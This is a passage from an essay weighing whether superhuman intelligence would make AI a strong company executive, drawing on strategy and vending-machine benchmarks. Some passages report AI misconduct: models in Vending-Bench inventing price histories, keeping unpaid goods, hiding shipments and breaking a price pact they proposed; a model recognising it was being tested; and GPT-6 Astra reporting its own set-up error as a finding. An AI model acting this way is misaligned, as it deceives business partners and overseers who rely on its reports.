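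Universality concerns what a machine can eventually calculate, regardless of how long it takes. If one universal computer solves a problem in a second, another that is a million times slower needs more than 11 days. Kosoy made this objection and added that two systems can be capable of learning the same things even though one needs far less data. In a contest, the faster learner could win long before the slower one caught up. An AI could therefore have an enormous advantage without passing any new threshold. Universality better supports the claim that people could understand an AI's plans, given enough time and help, than the claim that they could keep up with it.

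### What do animals and engineers suggest?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that fairly small changes in the brain gave humans their dominance over other animals. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis's objection that much larger increases in brain size before humans appeared brought no comparable gain in power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be to people as a person is to a mouse, but Davis asks whether the gap might be more like the one between an elephant and a mouse.

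Yudkowsky, who has also long held that returns are large, argues that the difference between an average person and Einstein is tiny next to the difference between a mouse and an average person. On his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander considers why people nevertheless differ so much at tasks like chess. One possible explanation is that random mutations make some people worse at thinking, much as breaking a part makes a machine worse. If so, how much people differ would be weak evidence of how hard it is to build something smarter than a person.

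Comparisons between humans and chimpanzees are suggestive but weak evidence about strategy, because chimpanzees have nothing like executive roles. Barak and Edelman also think the human advantage comes more from passing on knowledge than from individual intelligence. Even so, if sharing knowledge made humans powerful, an AI that shares it far better than humans do could gain a great deal.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives a more general reason not to extrapolate from past trends. By the 1970s, economists had seen unemployment fall when inflation rose. But when the Federal Reserve let inflation rise to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the relationship changed. Robert Lucas concluded that a past pattern may not hold when the conditions that produced it change. Yudkowsky applies this to the steady improvement of computer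 chips, whose pace depends on how fast human engineers think. Engineers who thought a million times faster would surely not still need 18 months to double a chip's power.

The measured return to executives' cognitive ability comes from a world in which they and all their rivals, employees and board members are human. It could rise or fall if AIs took any of these roles. An AI executive might exploit markets that no human understands, or find that rival AIs had already done so.

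The economist Robin Hanson, by contrast, trusts measured trends more than new theories about unfamiliar minds. That rule is sensible when the new case resembles the old ones, but it doesn't help much in choosing between the straight line and the levelling curve, because there are no human data in the range where they diverge.

### Are people already close to the limit?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), give a reason to expect returns to intelligence to level off. They argue that learning and tools limit what people can do much more than biology does, and that for many tasks people with good tools already perform close to the best possible level, with the remaining errors due to chance, which no amount of intelligence can remove.

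They make two predictions that events could prove wrong:

- AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.
- AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

The forecasting prediction had not been refuted by the summer of 2026, when the best AI systems had become about as good as professional forecasters. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the essay, argues that the evidence has refuted both predictions or soon will.

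Persuasion is harder to test, because researchers can't ask people to do themselves serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that existing tests involve little or no sacrifice, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity. Barak and Edelman are also sceptical that greater intelligence makes it much easier to manipulate people, and compare manipulation with trying to talk a child out of a toy. Kosoy replied that history is full of successful manipulation, and that someone ruthless enough to use intimidation could get the toy quite easily.

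If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about forecasting, that would weaken the case for AI strategists that depend on predicting events more than it would weaken the case for AIs that do many ordinary things faster or on a larger scale.

### Advantages that executives' scores don't measure

**Speed.** Nerve signals travel at up to about 100 metres a second, less than a millionth of the speed of light. Yudkowsky therefore thinks it is physically possible for a mind to think a million times faster than ours, and so do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. *Superintelligence 5*, from a reading group, notes that the outside world would seem very slow to such a mind. The advantage depends on how much of a job is thinking. If a ten-year strategy consists of one year of decisions and nine years of waiting for factories, customers and regulators, infinitely fast thinking would still leave nine years. Narayanan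 and Kapoor add that speed is irrelevant to most tasks, and that people can build narrow tools for the few that need it, such as controlling a nuclear reactor.

A chief executive who works 2,500 hours a year and has 200,000 employees could give each of them 45 seconds of that time. An AI could run enough copies of itself to follow every employee's work and remember all of it.

**Copies that share what they learn.** In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that most people focus too much on how clever individual AIs will be. He imagines an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whose copies replace all 30,000 middle managers and send what they learn back to a central AI. The copies would have the same goals and skills, so the company would waste less effort on misunderstandings and office politics. A firm could also copy its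 most successful teams exactly, which no human company can do. Patel is only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms would work.

Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025) raises the possibility that Patel got the idea from Garett Jones, an economist who argues that a nation's average IQ matters much more for its people's prosperity than their individual IQs do. If something similar is true of companies, studies of individual executives miss a large part of what ability could do for a firm.

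Yudkowsky would put less weight on copies. He ranks having more minds below having larger or faster ones, and ranks better-designed minds highest, because no number of chimpanzees can match one person's intellectual work. But part of his reasoning is that separate minds can exchange only limited information, and Patel's copies would exchange it much better than people do.

Exact copies of a mind, given the same information, would make nearly the same mistakes, so a company that followed one mind's vision could be wrong throughout its operations. Patel doesn't emphasise this weakness. Averaging the estimates of 100 advisers cuts the typical error by 90% if their errors are independent, but by only 29% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

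Patel also suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for its central AI, which could simulate many possible five-year plans. That spending makes sense only if better judgement keeps improving the firm's results, which Barak and Edelman dispute. The case for copying managers is stronger, because a firm could gain from it even if the copies were no wiser than a good human manager. Patel sees limits here too, because the firm would still need markets to find out whether its plans worked, and shareholders would find it even harder to supervise managers who knew vastly more than they did.

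### Who would the AI compete against?

Nearly all these advantages would matter against people without AI, but Barak and Edelman expect the AI's rivals to have AI too. Barak replied to Kosoy that short-term AI systems would do the work that needs speed or memory. A human chief executive could have thousands of AI assistants reading reports and following projects, and would still make the strategic decisions.

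Barak and Edelman's best argument for this arrangement is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Humanity took thousands of years to discover quantum mechanics, but undergraduates can now learn it. If an AI adviser can explain why its plan is good, the human executive gets most of the benefit without being clever enough to invent the plan. An AI leader would keep an advantage only where it can't explain its plan, or where waiting for a person's approval takes too long.

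Waiting for a human to review an AI's decisions could be a serious problem. If an executive can properly review 20 decisions a day and a rival company's AI makes 2,000, the executive must approve 99% of their own AI's decisions unread or fall behind. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee human chief executives leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI. If they did, AI would in practice be running their companies.

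In chess, human help seems to have stopped being useful as computers improved. Teams of a person and a computer consistently beat computers alone in the 1990s and 2000s. Barak and Edelman say in a footnote that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero's release, presumably because the human would add nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor agree about chess but think few real tasks resemble it, since chess rewards rapid calculation. Company strategy has no fixed rules and depends on what people want, so a human could remain useful for longer than in chess, though not necessarily forever.

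Kosoy doubts that short-term AI can simply turn a person into a scaled-up version of themselves, because people would have to specify what each system should do, which can be hard even for a short task. Barak replied that hacking is quite well specified, because people can check whether an attack works. Kosoy largely accepted the example but asked how anyone could verify that defences against a biological attack had no gaps.

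Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) describes a race between people with AI and AI acting alone, which Narayanan hopes policy will help people win. Narayanan considers it dystopian for AIs to own and run companies, even if the AIs behave well, and wants governments to prevent it. A law against this could preserve human control even if AI executives were better at the job, but only among companies and countries that obeyed it.

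The comparison also assumes that the AI advisers are loyal. Another commenter on the 2022 essay pointed out that people might come to depend on AIs to contain other AIs, and that the defending AIs could switch sides. People would then face the AIs almost unaided, just when they most needed help.

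## How well do AI systems perform at strategy and management?

Newer AI models usually beat older ones in tests of business strategy, but a model that leads in other fields can do badly. Models have been better than managers and investors at predicting which projects would raise the most money, and newer ones have earned more from running a simulated vending machine. But in a simulation of a larger company, the most advanced models of late 2025 did worse than lighter models from earlier that year. No test covers anything like running a real company for ten years.

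### Picking winners

The first studies compared models' ratings of business plans with experts' ratings. In Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim's *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), GPT-3.5's scores for start-up strategies correlated at 0.52 with those of expert judges. This correlation doesn't show that the model's scores were accurate, because the experts may be poor at predicting which start-ups will succeed.

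For *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde asked 19 language models in autumn 2025 which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a site where the public backs new products. The projects were still raising money, and all had launched after the models' training data ended. The researchers posted the predictions online before anyone knew the results, then compared them with the real outcomes.

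Each model read two 500-word project summaries at a time, wrote an analysis and chose a winner. It judged every pair of the 30 projects twice, once in each order, for a total of 870 choices (30 × 29). Each project's number of wins determined its rank. A group of 346 managers divided the same 870 choices among themselves, and three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper, while being filmed and without using any technology.

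| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

The investors are a better test of human skill than the managers, whom the researchers recruited online and paid $7.50 plus a chance of a bonus. Gemini's lead over the best investor is large but uncertain, since chance would produce a gap that size about one time in 16. The comparison is also between the best of 19 models and the best of three investors, so there were more chances for a model to score well by luck. Most of the GPT-5 variants scored between 0.67 and 0.71, but their rankings were so similar that their scores hardly count as separate evidence.

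More capable models didn't reliably do better. The smallest GPT-5 variant did much worse than the other GPT-5 variants, but a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters beat one with 27 billion, and Claude models came near the bottom although they were among the most advanced available. Some of this is surely noise, because with only 30 projects, a model whose true correlation is 0.60 will score outside 0.46 to 0.71 about a third of the time.

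Csaszar and colleagues present the tournament as a step towards an AI chief executive. But Kickstarter projects finish raising money within weeks, and Barak and Edelman list a similar task, picking stocks for next week, as a short-term goal. They could accept that AI is better than people at the tournament's task and still doubt that it would run a company better.

### Eight years at a battery company

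Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, tested something closer to a chief executive's job. They had 34 language models play Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use to teach strategy, in which the player manages a battery maker for eight years. An established type of battery brings in about 80% of revenue at first but will decline. A newer type brings in the rest, and its sales could grow quickly if the company improves it over several years.

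Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a small research budget. Players lose their job if they miss the forecasts too badly or lose money three years in a row. They run out of cash if they put everything into the new battery too early, and their company shrinks if they ignore it. The best results usually come from protecting the old business while making modest, early and steady investments in the new one.

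The score gives equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new battery. Allen and McDonald compared the models with 249 MBA students playing for the first time.

Scores rose with each generation until early 2025. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse than the students, but o3-mini, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash beat the students' average. The trend then reversed, and more advanced models, including o3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, scored below the students. They tended to make high profits from the old battery and invest too little in the new one. In one run, GPT-5 stopped all research on the new battery, citing "long lead times".

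The reversal is unlikely to be a quirk of the set-up, because it also appeared in an easier version of the game in which nobody gets fired. Memory of the game doesn't seem to explain the good scores either. Four of six models could explain how to win when asked about Back Bay Battery by name, so Allen and McDonald renamed the company and its products. None of the six could give useful advice when asked about the renamed game.

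The choice of goal matters more. The instructions didn't tell the models what to maximise, and two of the three measures reward growth, so a model that aimed for profit could succeed and still get a low score. When Allen and McDonald added instructions to focus on the new technology, the most advanced models improved slightly, but they still scored lower than the lighter models had under the original instructions. The lighter models now overspent on the new battery, and the simulation fired them early. Newer models now did better than older ones, but the average score was much lower.

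The students also had an advantage because their course covered the tension between old and new technologies. The game is designed to teach that established firms should invest before the old business fails. GPT-5's caution would have looked wise if the new battery had flopped. The result is therefore decent evidence that the newest models of 2025 favoured safe short-term profit, but weaker evidence that they were worse strategists in general.

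### Advisers who disagree

*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can reconcile conflicting advice. In each of 13 scenarios, the model considers the views of the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing, and decides how much money to move between the company's business units. The study grades each plan by a fixed set of rules.

Five models scored between 64 and 74. All were best at producing plans that obeyed the company's constraints and worst at judging how bold to be. Some followed a single adviser or failed to account for what the company had done in earlier rounds. Models that engaged more with the disagreement tended to act less decisively.

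These scores are weak evidence of whether more capable models make better executives. The five, which Dai and colleagues call "frontier models", are small or old models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, and each played each scenario only once. Nemotron-9B had the lowest overall score but scored 86 on the hardest scenarios, where the overall winner, Gemma-4-27B, scored 64. The rules also reward plans the designers considered sensible, not plans that made a company money. The study compares the models with one another rather than with executives.

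### Do people with AI advisers choose better?

Barak and Edelman prefer a human chief executive with AI advisers, but this arrangement depends on the human recognising good advice. Allen and McDonald describe a 2023 experiment in which 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked with or without GPT-4. GPT-4 improved the quality of their work by more than 40% on many tasks. But on a business case that required them to piece together messy information about one firm, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right recommendation, though graders gave their write-ups higher marks.

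GPT-4 is very old now, and a better model would presumably have given better advice on that case. But the AI made wrong answers more convincing, which is worrying. If experienced consultants can't tell good advice from bad, a human chief executive gets less from an AI adviser than Barak and Edelman expect.

In the Kickstarter tournament, teams that combined people and models did no better than the best model, Gemini, did alone. But nobody knew beforehand that Gemini would come first, and a manager who relied on one of the Claude models instead would have done much worse. Combining several opinions could therefore still have been the sensible choice.

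### A year with a vending machine

The longest-running evidence on model generations comes from *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by Andon Labs, a company that studies autonomous AI. The model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It finds suppliers online, negotiates with them by email, orders stock and sets prices. Some suppliers cheat or go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the bank balance at the end.

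The table lists average balances over five or six runs. The figures for GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 are from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Developer | Model | Average balance after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
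| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | $7,524 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | $9,047 |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |

The record bank balance has risen by about $822 a month, almost in a straight line, with no sign of levelling off. Whether this shows diminishing returns depends on how we measure ability. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every six months, as Barak assumed in 2025, the record rises by about $4,900 with each doubling. The return is therefore constant per doubling but shrinks with each extra hour of task length.

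Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Vending-Bench 2* that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. That is four times the record, and at the current rate of improvement AI would need almost five more years to reach it. Andon Labs calculated the figure without having people play the game. Scores must eventually flatten even if models keep improving, because one machine can serve only so many customers.

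### Where the newest models go wrong

Anthropic's newer model, Opus 5.5, earned $1,947 less than Opus 5, but the difference is within the $2,094 margin that Andon Labs gives for Opus 5's average.

Claude Fable 5.2, a still more capable model, ranked only 12th in November, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model recognised the test and remembered details of how the simulation works from a paper about it. It suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt, and it took customers' complaints for test questions. It also haggled weakly and placed only orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices.

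*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) calls the same model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, meaning a system as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. So general ability doesn't guarantee a good result in this test. But a model that thinks its suppliers are fake may behave quite differently in a real business. Its suspicion was partly justified, since the test does include dishonest suppliers.

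Andon Labs also had GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 compete at the same location. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and averaged $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. Its lead over Opus 5.5 was 30%, down from 56% when each ran a machine alone. Four games are too few to tell whether competition generally narrows the gap between models.

Some of the profit came from cheating. Opus 5.5 invented price histories when dealing with suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments. In an earlier competition, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). A real company that behaved like this could lose its suppliers or end up in court. A one-year balance probably overstates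 how good these strategies are, because reputational damage can take longer to show.

### Real shops

AI agents did badly when they first ran real businesses. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly intervened to help. The agents handled small tasks well but struggled with long-term planning and general judgment, and they often put pleasing customers ahead of profit. One agent offered customers credits tied to its Happy Hour price, in effect taking out a loan on terrible terms.

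Andon Labs also worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, in which Claude models run small shops for real customers. Futurism describes a trial in a newspaper's offices, where one agent ran a large vending kiosk and another acted as its chief executive. The AI started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business even with the chief executive agent in place.

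Simulated profits have grown a lot since 2025, but these trials suggest that real profits might not grow as much. Sales in the simulation follow rules about price, season and weather, but real customers can persuade an overly compliant agent to buy almost anything.

### Open-ended office work

A chief executive has to decide which ideas are worth pursuing and notice when a plan isn't good enough. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that AI models are still weak at this. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

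On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These would be serious weaknesses in a strategist. An AI can draft many plans quickly, but that is of little use if it can't tell which is best or keeps choosing the first.

GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, though they roughly tie on Epoch's index of general capability. The ranking differs again on Vending-Bench, where Fable 5.2 did poorly. Models with the same general ability can evidently differ a lot in judgment, much as executives with the same IQ can.

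Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had reported the month before, in *We tried to automate Epoch*, that earlier models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that call for judgment. GPT-6 Astra, for example, could suggest promising research directions, but when it ran an experiment it allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a major finding about the models instead of a mistake in its own set-up.

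These averages somewhat understate what AI can do at work, because Epoch removed a simple chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. Any test that drops tasks once AI can do them will understate its abilities in this way.

Models also fall short at discovery even when success is easy to measure. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the agents hadn't seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement from the human researchers' method, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

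### How has the 2022 prediction held up?

The first half of Barak and Edelman's prediction was that AI would surpass people at tasks with checkable results within a "few decades". At least in programming and mathematics, this is coming true faster than they predicted.

Progress on other checkable work is slower. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators decide whether a paying client would accept the result. The best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% when the index began to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. These projects have short-term goals in Barak and Edelman's sense, because a client can judge a drawing or an animation on delivery. So AI can still be far behind people on work that doesn't involve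 long-range strategy.

The second half, about long-term strategy, is much harder to check. AI models do seem worse at running businesses than at programming, as Barak and Edelman would expect. But they claim that even a *superhuman* AI would have little advantage as a chief executive, and we can't test that with today's models, which haven't matched a good human strategy for running a single vending machine.

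We also can't infer much about AI's ability from the fact that companies haven't put it in charge. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), an essay introducing a special issue of *Strategy Science*, separates what AI can do in strategy from how much discretion firms give it. Firms need ways to verify an AI's decisions and hold someone responsible for them, so they might keep a human chief executive long after an AI could do the job better.

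### Why does AI lag at strategy?

Strategy may reward intelligence less than other work does, AI may get too little feedback to learn strategy, or the tests may be too short and noisy to show a gain. These explanations predict different results, and more than one could be true.

If intelligence helped only a little with strategy, scores should rise as models improve until they reach roughly the level of a competent person, then stay flat. The best hint of such a plateau comes from the Kickstarter tournament, where most of the GPT-5 variants did about equally well despite differing in size and in how much they reason before answering. Perhaps they had found nearly all the useful information in the summaries, and the rest of the outcome depended on chance.

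Vending-Bench is evidence against this explanation, at least for small businesses, because better strategies would still earn far more than current models do, and newer models keep narrowing the gap. The Back Bay Battery results don't fit it well either. Weak returns to intelligence would make scores level off, but the most advanced models' scores fell.

Scarce feedback explains that fall better. A model learning to program can try thousands of solutions and get results within seconds, while a ten-year strategy gives one result per decade. Allen and McDonald suspect that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on tests in other fields, possibly at the expense of looking ahead. A model trained mostly on problems with quick, definite answers might well choose a sure profit this year over an uncertain one in year seven.

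Epoch's results also favour this explanation. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered version of a graphic that one of Epoch's designers had kept clean and simple. Good design is hard for a program to grade, and designing a graphic takes hours at most, so a long planning horizon can't be the problem. The training-method experiment fits less well, because the agents could measure their own progress and still achieved little. But testing a training method takes much more time and money than running a piece of code, so they still got much less feedback than a programmer does.

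Noise accounts for many of the odd rankings. The Kickstarter tournament used 30 projects, but it would need roughly 500 to distinguish reliably between a model with a true correlation of 0.60 and one with 0.70. The study of conflicting advisers has only 13 scenarios and one run of each, and the gap between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 on Vending-Bench could easily be luck. But noise can't explain why several of the most advanced models neglected the new battery across repeated runs, or why the real shops lost money.

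A more basic problem is that the tests are short. An AI that excelled at ten-year plans would have little chance to show it in a one-year game, and an AI that made quick profits by ruining its reputation could come first.

Scarce feedback seems to explain more of the current lag than weak returns to intelligence do. This only partly undermines Barak and Edelman's case, because they also argued that training by trial and error gets much harder as the horizon grows. If AI has to learn long-term strategy from its own successes and failures, it could remain mediocre for a long time, even if a better strategist would gain enormously. But people also learn strategy by studying history, working on smaller problems and reasoning about what rivals will do, and AI can do all of these without waiting ten years for a result.
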